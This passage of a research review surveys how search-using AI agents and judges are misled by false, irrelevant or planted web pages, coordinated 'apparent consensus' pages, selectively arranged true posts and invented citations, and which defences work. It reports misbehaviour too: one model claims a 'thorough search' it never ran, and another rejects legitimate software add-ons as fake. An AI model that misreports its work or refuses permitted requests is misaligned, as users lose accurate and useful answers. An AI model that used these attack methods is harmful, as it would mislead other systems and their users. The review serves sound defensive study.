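The researchers then used BrowseComp-Plus, a version with a fixed collection of documents, each labelled by whether it supports the answer. They removed all the supporting documents from the search index and let the models search what was left. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right at least once in four attempts.

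| Model | No search | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with none. The paper's explanation is that agents guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it, so they struggle when they find no confirmation. Their behaviour in ordinary searches gives this some support. More than half of the queries were built on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a document. When agents retrieved a supporting document, they used it less than a third of the time. Both measures are rough, though. A query that starts from the model's own reasoning can explore a new idea rather than confirm a guess, and the researchers counted a document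 as used only if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds.

Confirmation also can't fully explain the results. An agent that kept its first answer whatever it found would have scored about the same with the depleted index as without search. These agents missed questions they could have answered without search, so either they took the lack of support as a reason to doubt their first answer or something else led them to change it.

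The remaining documents may have distracted the judges. BrowseComp-Plus includes many of them because they look relevant but don't help, and the researchers acknowledge that they could mislead agents. The researchers didn't test an empty index or one with only irrelevant documents, so their results can't distinguish the effect of distraction from the effect of failing to find confirmation.

The instructions could also explain part of the fall. Without search, the models were told to make their best guess and commit to it, while the standard search instructions told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that suspected the right answer but couldn't verify it therefore had more reason to withhold it when searching, and the scores don't distinguish withheld answers from wrong ones.

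The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model got more than 2 per cent right without search. With search, 11 models averaged between 28 and 43 per cent, compared with 51 to 77 per cent on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, so prior knowledge probably accounts for much of the gap. But the models found many answers they couldn't have known beforehand, so they don't use search only to confirm answers they already have.

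### Irrelevant documents and false ones

An experiment with irrelevant documents helps separate the two explanations. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) intercepted the searches of 12 question-answering systems and had another model write the single document that each search returned. These documents could be accurate but irrelevant, or relevant but false. The systems were versions of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and several small open models trained to search. Each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which mostly covers general knowledge, and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus.

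Eleven of the systems also answered the questions without search. Their published results imply that on HotpotQA they were right about 44 per cent of the time without search, and about 36 per cent of the time whether the documents they were given were unhelpful or false. This suggests that a failed search can make a model abandon a correct answer even when the results contain no near miss. The drop was much smaller than in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, however, so near misses may still explain part of the drop there.

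The systems failed differently with false documents than with irrelevant ones. On HotpotQA, the 12 systems averaged 44 per cent wrong answers with false documents and 29 per cent with irrelevant ones. With irrelevant documents, they more often said they didn't know, ran out of searches or failed to give a usable answer.

Without search, no system was right more than 2 per cent of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, so the systems had almost no prior knowledge to use. When every document was false, they averaged 0.3 per cent right, and 41 per cent of their answers were confidently wrong. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort was right 66 per cent of the time without search and still 60 per cent with only false documents. A system that seems to resist false evidence on HotpotQA may therefore be answering from memory. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem only for models that can't answer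 its questions from memory, and the larger models in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment could answer some of them.

Rousseau and colleagues also tested a mixture in which each document was equally likely to be true or false. The table gives percentages for both question sets combined. In the remaining runs, the system gave either no answer or a "don't know" response.

| System | Right, all true | Right, half true | Right, all false | Wrong, all true | Wrong, half true | Wrong, all false |
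|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 81 | 68 | 31 | 12 | 18 | 33 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 71 | 55 | 29 | 15 | 19 | 26 |
| DR-Tulu | 60 | 44 | 11 | 28 | 39 | 59 |
| Search-R1 | 80 | 51 | 11 | 20 | 49 | 90 |

Search-R1 came close to following whatever it retrieved. It almost never said that it didn't know, and when the documents were accurate but seemed to come from junk websites, it was still right 79 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini at low effort was more cautious and declined to answer in 45 per cent of cases when every document was false. At high effort, it was too cautious about sources that looked like junk. It kept searching until it reached its limit of 100 searches in 63 per cent of cases, and its accuracy fell from 63 to 33 per cent.

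The mixture of true and false documents was easier to handle than a planned deception would be. The true documents drew on the same evidence, while the false ones didn't have to agree with one another, so a system that searched several times could look for the answer that kept recurring. Some falsehoods were also crude. One document described the composer Debussy as a 17th-century inventor of the rules of the fugue. A persuader would write something more plausible, so models that resisted these documents might not resist a careful forgery.

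### Conflicting results from the real web

Real search results can mislead a model even when nobody has manipulated them. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for which searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages, and compared models' answers with and without search. The models were answering questions, not judging.

Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 38 to 64 per cent but cut DeepSeek-R1's from 22 to 11 per cent. GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, while DeepSeek-R1 received Google results in its prompt. GPT-5 was also tested after the questions had appeared online, so it may have had access to some of the answers.

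With search, DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy on the questions it had answered best without it. Its accuracy fell from 33 to 15 per cent on questions whose answers never change, but rose from 6 to 8 per cent on those whose answers usually change within a year. GPT-4.1 also fell on the unchanging questions, from 22 to 18 per cent, and rose on the fast-changing ones, from 2 to 17 per cent. This is what one would expect from models that follow search results too readily, because they gain where they know nothing and lose where they were already right. The questions overstate how often this happens, since Pham and colleagues refined them until several models repeatedly failed.

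### A wrong answer stated before the search

In these experiments, any first answer came from the model's own memory and was not part of the conversation. But a judge reads a candidate answer before it sees any evidence. The closest test of that situation is *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* by Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026). They collected wrong answers that four open models had given from memory to BrowseComp-Plus questions, then put each one into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a claim by the user.

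In the main test, the models received passages containing the right answer instead of searching for them. Each model got the same passages with and without the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No stated answer | Model's own confident answer | User insists and asks for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
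| Qwen3.5 35B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

Three of the models nearly always followed the passages over their own earlier answer. An insistent user had more effect than the earlier answer did. Nemotron repeated the user's wrong answer 49 per cent of the time, while gpt-oss did so less than 5 per cent of the time and more often declined to answer. Declining may have been a response to the request for confirmation, which only the insistent user's wording included.

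The wrong answer had much more influence when the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. When the models committed to an answer, they repeated the wrong one 59 per cent of the time if they had originally stated it with doubt, and 82 per cent if they had stated it confidently. Gemma declined to answer 383 of these questions when no answer was stated, but adopted its own confident wrong answer for 160 of them after seeing it. Most of these models, then, use a stated answer more to fill in for missing evidence than to override good evidence.

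Pagadala and colleagues next let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron run their own searches on 100 questions. Stating a wrong answer with some doubt raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2 to 10 per cent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 to 21 per cent for Nemotron. But Qwen3.5's accuracy fell only from 29 to 26 per cent, and Nemotron's rose from 13 to 19 per cent, so the stated answer must mostly have replaced other failures rather than correct answers.

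The damage doesn't seem to have happened during retrieval. Qwen3.5 mentioned the wrong answer in its queries 9 percentage points more often, but the pages it found differed from those found in an ordinary run no more than the pages from two ordinary runs differed from each other. Neither model became less likely to find pages containing the right answer.

A smaller test of what happens after retrieval, with about 25 questions per model, placed a page containing the right answer at the top of the first results. The models opened a source with the decisive evidence in only 36 to 46 per cent of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation worked much better, raising accuracy over unaided search by 57 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though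 it had the passage from the start. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave a readable answer.

Unopened pages and unfinished runs were common whether or not the conversation contained a wrong answer, so they are general weaknesses of these agents, not effects of persuasion. They still matter for a judge, because it can't use a page to correct a false claim if it never opens that page.

Retrieval was still a serious problem, even though the stated answer didn't make it worse. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six question-answering agents on the same benchmark, without manipulating the documents or suggesting an answer. For five of them, between 52 and 64 per cent of failures occurred because no document containing the answer appeared in the search results. In the other failures, the agent found such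 a document but still didn't answer correctly.

### What carries over to judges

The candidate answer gives a judge something to confirm even when the judge has no opinion of its own. The experiments with stated answers suggest that a wrong candidate answer will influence a judge most when the search finds nothing decisive. Judges may be more sceptical than these agents because they are instructed to assess the answer. But a persuader can choose a more convincing falsehood than a model's own mistake and can publish pages that support it.

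A failed search may also lead a judge that must say "true" or "false" to reject a correct candidate, as SAGE did when its search results didn't mention the wushu tournament. A question-answering agent that loses confidence in the right answer may instead give another answer or none.

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) tested a judge, built on small Llama 3.1 models, that labelled 500 claims using a fixed store of documents. To search the store, the judge wrote an imaginary fact-checking article about each claim and looked for similar documents. The researchers told it to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides.

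The slant of the article changed which documents the system found. Of all the documents found using either the supporting or the refuting articles, only about 42 per cent were found using both. But the share of claims that received each verdict moved by no more than 4 percentage points from the system's usual results. This is encouraging, although individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The test was also weaker than intended, because the model refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 19 per cent of the claims.

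Bakke and Heggelund also had a Llama model label the same claims from memory. Their figures imply that when the model judged a claim true, the system with documents agreed only about 38 per cent of the time. The system agreed with 81 per cent of the model's "refuted" verdicts, but it refuted two thirds of all the claims anyway. The system was clearly not just repeating the answers the model gave from memory.

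One of the claims, that the actor Sean Connery had refused in a letter to Steve Jobs to appear in an Apple commercial, shows how a candidate answer can shape a search. Before looking at any evidence, the model wrote one article supporting the claim and another refuting it. In the first, it wrote that a biography of Jobs had revealed an approach to Connery about an advertisement for the Apple II computer. In the second, it called the story a popular myth. A search based on the supporting article will favour pages about Jobs's life and early Apple advertising, while one based on the refuting article will favour pages that debunk rumours. When the model judged the claim from memory, it wrote that it had conducted "a thorough search", although it had no search tool.

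A judge that writes short queries faces the same choice. Searching for "Sean Connery letter refusing Steve Jobs Apple commercial" assumes the letter is real and favours pages that tell the story, whether or not it is true. Adding the word "hoax" favours pages that dispute it. "Did Apple ask Sean Connery to appear in a commercial?" is more neutral, but could miss a page that discusses only the letter. SAGE avoids this problem at first by searching from the question alone, but a judge given only a claim would have to write the question itself.

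Leaving the candidate out of every query would also have a drawback, because a correct candidate can help the judge find evidence. When Pagadala and colleagues stated the right answer before the search, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 29 to 46 per cent and Nemotron's from 13 to 34 per cent, and both found more of the pages containing the answer. A judge could start with a neutral query and use the candidate's wording later. *FVA-RAG* (2025) goes further and suggests treating a draft answer as a hypothesis and searching specifically for evidence against it. For the Connery claim, that would mean looking for signs that someone had invented the letter, even if earlier searches had returned only pages that quoted it.

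## Can a judge tell independent sources from coordinated ones?

If a judge checking the Connery letter finds ten pages that quote it, but nine of them copied the tenth, the judge has only one report. Agreement between sources adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their conclusions independently, and a persuader can create agreement by publishing several pages.

### What three agreeing reports are worth

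Suppose a judge thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then finds a report that it is true. Sources like this one are right 80 per cent of the time, so the report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the judge's odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × (0.80 / 0.20)

The first report raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. If two more sources investigate independently and agree, each multiplies the odds by four again, giving 64:1, or 98.5 per cent. If they copy the first report, the odds stay at 4:1. A judge that mistook the copies for independent reports would estimate its risk of error at 1.5 per cent when it was 20 per cent.

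Planted pages can be even weaker evidence than copies of an honest report. If a persuader would publish the same pages whether or not the claim was true, the pages are equally likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the judge's odds shouldn't change however many of these pages it finds.

Real sources often fall between independence and copying. For example, two newspapers may rely on the same press release but each interview a different witness. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65 per cent of the time. They are worth three if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if they always err together.

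For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, there is a general formula. If *k* sources have errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth this many independent sources:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

When the correlation between sources is 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. A judge can apply this only if it knows how its sources are related, and search results rarely show that.

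### Recognising a shared origin without acting on it

Even when a model can work out that two documents share an origin, it may not use that knowledge. Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) with medical papers, because a single clinical trial often produces several publications. One claim was that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The initial evidence came from the STRIVE trial, and the additional paper was either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report on a separate trial, ARISE.

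When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two additional papers was independent, it chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, they asked it to combine the STRIVE evidence with the later STRIVE analysis, and it marked the analysis as independent corroboration all five times. The same happened with two other medical claims.

In two further cases, a more explicit prompt labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine the evidence trial by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none in each case, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. The evidence is limited because repeated attempts with the same papers aren't independent tests, and results for four smaller models were mixed. GPT-5.5 was acting as a judge, but it was given unmanipulated papers rather than searching for them, so the study doesn't test the effect of search.

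Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between checking and deciding. They gave 12 models questions with proposed answers and, in separate trials, asked them to check the same answers. On logic problems, the models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers that they correctly rejected when asked only to check them. A judge might identify two pages as copies when asked, but still count both in its verdict.

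Kawada and Kellis also found that models more readily accepted wrong answers they were already inclined to give. This matters because a judge's prior can look like independent confirmation of a page when it isn't. If the judge learned a false claim from the web in training and then finds a page repeating it, the judge's belief and the page may both come from the same original mistake.

### Planted agreement among real search results

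SearchGEO (Chen and colleagues, June 2026) is the most detailed test of false agreement. It gave 13 search agents 44 requests for recommendations, divided equally between health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each agent answered every request once with real, stored Google results and six times with planted pages among them, for a total of 308 cases per model.

The planted pages promoted an invented product or service and replaced one or three of the ten results. The first search always returned them. None of the agents recommended the invented products when the results included no planted pages.

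Three of the six attacks used pages that looked like credible evidence:

- **Forged authority:** one page imitated an authoritative source, such as an institution's study.
- **Apparent consensus:** three pages of different types, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, supported the product without mentioning one another.
- **Both combined:** a review cited an authoritative-looking page, and a forum post cited both.

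The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The first column of figures averages all six attacks.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Apparent consensus | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
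| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Average | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

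The overall rates understate how often the better attacks succeeded, because they include three attacks that almost never worked. Two of those hid text in the page, and the third, which put the claim in the search snippet but not in the page itself, succeeded in 1.2 per cent of cases. Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate was 31.4 per cent, but it recommended the invented product nearly three quarters of the time when three pages seemed to agree.

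The combined attack's success is surprising because its pages openly depended on one another. A careful reader could have traced the review and the forum post to a single source, and so given them less weight than three seemingly unconnected pages. But the linked pages were more persuasive to most of the models. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need both an authoritative source and agreement among sources before they recommend an unfamiliar product.

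The combined attack's success rate also varied by subject. It was 66 per cent for consumer technology and 42 per cent for law, but only 23 per cent for health and 18 per cent for finance. Even when the attack failed, it moved the answer substantially towards the persuader's claim in 15 per cent of cases, for example to one that presented the product more favourably without recommending it.

Planted product pages could already influence search agents when hidden commands were the main method. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025), such a page raised the rate at which Bing Copilot recommended a fictitious camera from 34 to 59 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for cameras from established brands. The researchers disclosed these tests to the affected companies in March 2024. They had told the search engine to look at their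 website, so they also assumed that the planted page would reach the model. Hidden commands almost never worked in SearchGEO, which suggests that models have become better at ignoring commands in web pages, although the tests differ in other ways.

Nestaas and colleagues also found that when several sellers manipulated their pages, all of them got fewer recommendations than if none had. Competing persuaders may therefore partly cancel each other out, but a single persuader with several pages does not face this problem.

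### Different pages persuade more than repeated ones

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to examine the effect of agreement more closely. Showing it two or three copies of the same authoritative-looking page worked about as well as showing it one. Adding different pages that supported the same product raised the success rate from 39 per cent with one page to 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three.

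The position of the pages in the search results made no clear difference. Three apparently independent pages succeeded 77 per cent of the time at the top, 64 per cent in the middle and 77 per cent at the bottom, and the variation could be due to chance.

Gemini 3 Flash did not count an exact copy as new evidence, but it treated three differently written pages as three sources, although one persuader had produced them all. Since language models can easily rewrite a page, removing duplicates alone would give a judge little protection.

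Even plain repetition can sway other models. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product, asking which fact was correct. The models generally favoured facts attributed to government agencies over those from newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. But repeating the fact from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

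The two results may differ because of the task. Schuster and colleagues' models had to choose between two invented facts, with no prior knowledge to help, so a small influence could decide the answer. Gemini 3 Flash had real search results and could recommend a familiar product. It is also newer than the models Schuster and colleagues tested. Extra training reduced those models' bias towards repeated information by up to 79 per cent while preserving at least 72.5 per cent of their original preferences between sources.

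### Models rate their own manipulated answers too highly

Chen and colleagues tested whether models notice afterwards that their own answers look suspicious. They had the models rate the credibility of their answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1, and had GPT-5.4 mini rate the same answers. Every rater saw only the request and the answer, not the search results.

When the attack had succeeded, the models rated their own answers 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4 mini rated them 0.30. When the attack had failed, the ratings were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.75.

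Since all the raters had the same information, the gap reflects a difference between the models. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the most robust models in the main test, so it may have been more sceptical of unknown products. Alternatively, the other models may have rated their own answers more favourably. A separate model may therefore flag a manipulated answer that the original model would accept. But the ratings measure how credible an answer seems, not whether it is true, and a correct answer about an unfamiliar subject could also look odd.

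### Why one false article was enough in an invented web

The false article in *The Synthetic Web* did far more damage than a single page of forged authority did in SearchGEO, probably in large part because the models knew nothing about the invented events. Bayes' rule shows how much prior knowledge can matter. If a model thinks an unknown product has a 1 per cent chance of being the best choice, a report from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time should raise that to only about 4 per cent. Three such reports that appear independent would raise it to 39 per cent. If the model has no idea whether a claim is true and starts at 50 per cent, a single report would raise that to 80 per cent.

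A smaller test by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked models to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. GPT-5.4 mini had resisted more than 99 per cent of the attacks in the main test, but it recommended an invented skill in all 26 attacked cases, including all four with a single page of forged authority. Chen and colleagues think GPT models resisted the main attacks by relying on information from their training, which would have been little help with made-up skills for a new program. GPT-5.4 mini may also accept claims about software add-ons more readily than other claims.

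The tasks differ too. An agent recommending a password manager can ignore the planted page and name a well-known product. A judge ruling on an obscure claim has neither knowledge of the subject nor a familiar alternative, so its situation is probably closer to the one in *The Synthetic Web*.

### Defences and their costs

Chen and colleagues tried two defences on three of the more vulnerable models. One was a warning prompt with instructions to rank sources by quality, require two or three independent sources for a claim and treat web content as potentially hostile. The other was to run the model inside OpenClaw with its usual settings, except for a few changes that made the comparison fair. The table gives the average success rate of the six attacks in per cent.

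| Model | No defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The warning prompt helped all three models, but it didn't help Gemini 3 Flash against the combined attack, which succeeded 68 per cent of the time with the warning and 66 per cent without it. Requiring independent sources helps only if the model can recognise them, and attackers can write planted pages that look independent.

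OpenClaw helped two models but made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable, especially to forged authority, whose success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Chen and colleagues didn't identify which part of OpenClaw caused this, so developers can't assume a set-up that protects one model will protect another.

Suspicion can also keep a model from giving useful answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most robust model in the main test, where it often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. But when Chen and colleagues asked it about OpenClaw skills with clean search results, it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4 mini gave a useful answer in all ten.

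These false rejections may be specific to OpenClaw and to high-stakes requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made none in 11 clean cases about other software, or in four requests where the OpenClaw skill would only read information. Still, a judge with the same tendency would reject correct answers about products it didn't recognise. An attack success rate doesn't measure such mistakes, even when it is zero, so a test of a judge with web search should also include unfamiliar claims that are true.

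Telling a model to discount related sources can cause similar losses. Shao and colleagues gave four models six short reports from two labelled sources, and told them how reliable the reports were and how correlated reports from the same source were. The models estimated the probability that a statement was true, with or without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. The models weren't searching or judging answers, and the reports weren't planted.

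When all the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they discarded useful evidence, and their estimates were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were effectively copies. GPT-6 Luna became slightly more accurate even with independent reports, though it rarely followed the instruction exactly.

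The two strongest models therefore don't seem to need a crude rule when they have information about how the reports are related. On the open web that information would usually be missing, and the rule is hard to replace. A tool that traced pages to a common author or original document would address the problem more directly than a prompt, as Chen and colleagues also argue.

### Misleading a model with true statements

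Checking each source for accuracy wouldn't stop every coordinated attempt to mislead a judge, because a persuader can select and arrange true statements to suggest something false. Hu, He and colleagues tested this at the University of Liverpool in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026). They used 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The original dataset labels these rumours as false or unverified.

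For each rumour, GPT-4.1 mini played three roles. A writer chose true material about the event and built a story around it, an editor divided the story into a sequence of short posts, and a director checked the facts and asked for revisions until the posts seemed to support the rumour. No post was allowed to present the rumour as fact.

The model under test first read the posts and summarised what had happened, without knowing the rumour. It then read the rumour and decided whether the posts supported it. This second step is a judge's task, but the researchers supplied a simulated social media feed, so the model didn't search for anything.

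One rumour was that 13 hostages were held in a Sydney café during the 2014 siege. The posts reported that police had surrounded the café, hostages were visible through the windows, several people were involved and someone had counted 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages and gave its earlier summary a confidence of 0.88.

The conclusion follows only if everyone counted was a hostage, which isn't in any of the posts. The count could have included the gunman or people outside the café. Putting the number straight after the reports about hostages encourages the reader to connect them. A fact-checker could confirm every post and still miss the mistake, because the mistake is in how the reader connects them.

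Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, at 42 per cent, and the small Qwen2.5 3B, at 55 per cent. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is among the newest, so current models may do better.

The feeds seem to have caused most of this. In a separate test with 158 of the rumours, three small models accepted 6, 6 and 20 per cent of them when judging from memory, and 57, 60 and 89 per cent after reading the posts. The instructions for the two conditions differed, but this is one of the few direct comparisons between judging from memory and judging with manipulated evidence.

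The arrangement of the posts mattered as well as their content. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77 per cent with the full procedure and 27 per cent with a single prompt. Asking models to reason step by step raised acceptance from 68 to 71 per cent in one small model and from 75 to 82 per cent in another.

Some of the inferences were natural ones that a human reader might also make. The study didn't include human readers, so it can't show whether models are unusually easy to mislead in this way.

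### Why a vote and a second judge didn't help

Hu and colleagues next tested whether majority voting could correct the mistakes. Five separate runs of a model voted on each rumour, and the majority still accepted 60 to 75 per cent of the rumours, depending on the model family, compared with an average of 65 to 77 per cent for single runs in those families.

A majority vote can correct a mistake only if most of the runs avoid it. If each run had a 70 per cent chance of accepting any given rumour, independently of the others, a majority vote of five runs would accept 84 per cent of rumours. The actual rates were close to those of single runs, which suggests that the runs mostly accepted the same rumours. Five verdicts based on the same posts therefore provide little more evidence than one.

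A reviewing judge, based on a small DeepSeek model, then read the original posts and all five reports, and accepted 58 to 70 per cent of the rumours. Although the judge had everything it needed to spot the missing link, all five reports confidently skipped it. The judge might have done better if it had assessed the posts before reading the reports, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that.

Looking for the most influential post doesn't reliably reveal manipulation either. In a separate set of misleading feeds, Hu and colleagues identified the post that did most to make six models believe each rumour. Removing it made a model switch from accepting the rumour to rejecting it in 16 per cent of feeds, compared with 5 per cent when they removed a random post. But models responded to individual posts in similar ways when a feed really did support its conclusion, so a post may influence a judge strongly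 because it is misleading or because it is good evidence.

### Checking whether any post supports the claim

Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks support instead of influence. GPT-4.1 mini labels each post according to whether it would establish the claim if accurate, merely makes the claim more plausible, counts against it or is irrelevant. With *g*, *p* and *u* as the numbers of posts with the first three labels and *n* as the total number of posts, the monitor calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

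promotion score = (*g* + *p* − *u*) / (*n*/2, rounded up)

The monitor limits the score to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no single post would establish the claim. Suppose four of the six posts about the Sydney café make the claim of 13 hostages more plausible, and the other two are irrelevant. The score is 4/3, which the monitor reduces to 1, and it raises an alarm because no single post establishes the claim (*g* is 0). If one post had quoted police confirming 13 hostages, the monitor would not have raised an alarm.

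After an alarm, the model received a warning that the posts were consistent with the claim but didn't establish it. It could now also answer "uncertain". Hu and colleagues tested four small models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, building the feeds the same way for both. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers replaced them with fictional names and generated new feeds.

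These gains are less impressive than they look. Hu and colleagues counted "uncertain" as correct for a rumour and wrong for a true claim, and two thirds of the claims were rumours. A model that always answered "uncertain" would therefore have scored 66 per cent. The monitored models scored between 68 and 77 per cent with fictional names, and each did worse with real ones. The researchers also didn't test the "uncertain" option without the monitor, so some of the improvement may have come from letting the models withhold a verdict.

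The monitor also misses legitimate support. It found a post that would establish the claim in only 39 per cent of the feeds for true claims, and in 6 per cent of those for rumours. One reason is that it checks each post separately. If one post gives a plane's altitude at 9:30 and another gives a much lower altitude a minute later, only the two together show a rapid descent. A judge that rejected every claim that triggered an alarm would reject many true ones, so it is better to treat an alarm as a reason to search further or ask a person.

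A persuader willing to lie could also avoid the alarm by planting one page that states the claim outright. The monitor would count the page as direct support because it checks whether a post would establish the claim if it were accurate, not whether it is accurate. A judge would need to check both whether the sources establish the claim and whether they are genuine and independent. Citing the planted page in the candidate answer would help the judge find it, but would also show the judge exactly which source to check.

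## Do citations help the judge or the persuader?

A citation tells the judge which source to check, but it can also make a false answer look well researched. A judge can ask three questions about a citation:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say what the answer claims?
3. Is it reliable?

Suppose an answer names Thomas Germain as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cites the ranking on Germain's website. The answer passes the first two checks because the page exists and ranks Germain first, but it fails the third because he invented the contest behind the ranking. A judge that only compared the answer with the page would not detect the invention.

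### When the judge doesn't open the source

Many judges make none of these checks. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges choose the better of two answers to a scientific question, partly by how appropriately each uses citations. Their prompt includes the answers but not the cited papers, so they can assess the citations only from memory and by how they look.

Authority bias is a judge's tendency to favour answers that cite authorities. Early evidence for it was mixed. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested for the bias by attaching a reference to one of two answers and asking a model which was better. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that GPT-4o mini did not favour answers stuffed with genuine but often irrelevant references.

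Invented references seem to have greatly reduced the accuracy of three newer judges tested without search. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 pairs of right and wrong answers and had a language model add invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer. In the last column, the wrong answers had no added citations but sounded certain, while the right ones sounded hesitant.

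| Judge | Invented citations | Invented citations, judge warned | Invented citations, judge reviews its verdict | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 99.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 92.8 |

Yin and colleagues didn't report accuracy on unaltered answers, so the first column alone doesn't show how much harm the citations did. But the answers in the last column came from the same question set, and the judges chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time despite the misleading tone. The invented citations therefore probably lowered each judge's accuracy by at least 20 percentage points.

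Warning the judge about authority bias helped all three models. However, every answer with added citations was wrong, so a judge that always chose the other answer would have scored 100 per cent. The test can't show whether a warned judge would also distrust genuine citations.

Asking the judge to review its own verdict helped less than warning it from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes on review, compared with 62 with the warning. In the uncorrected cases, it typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

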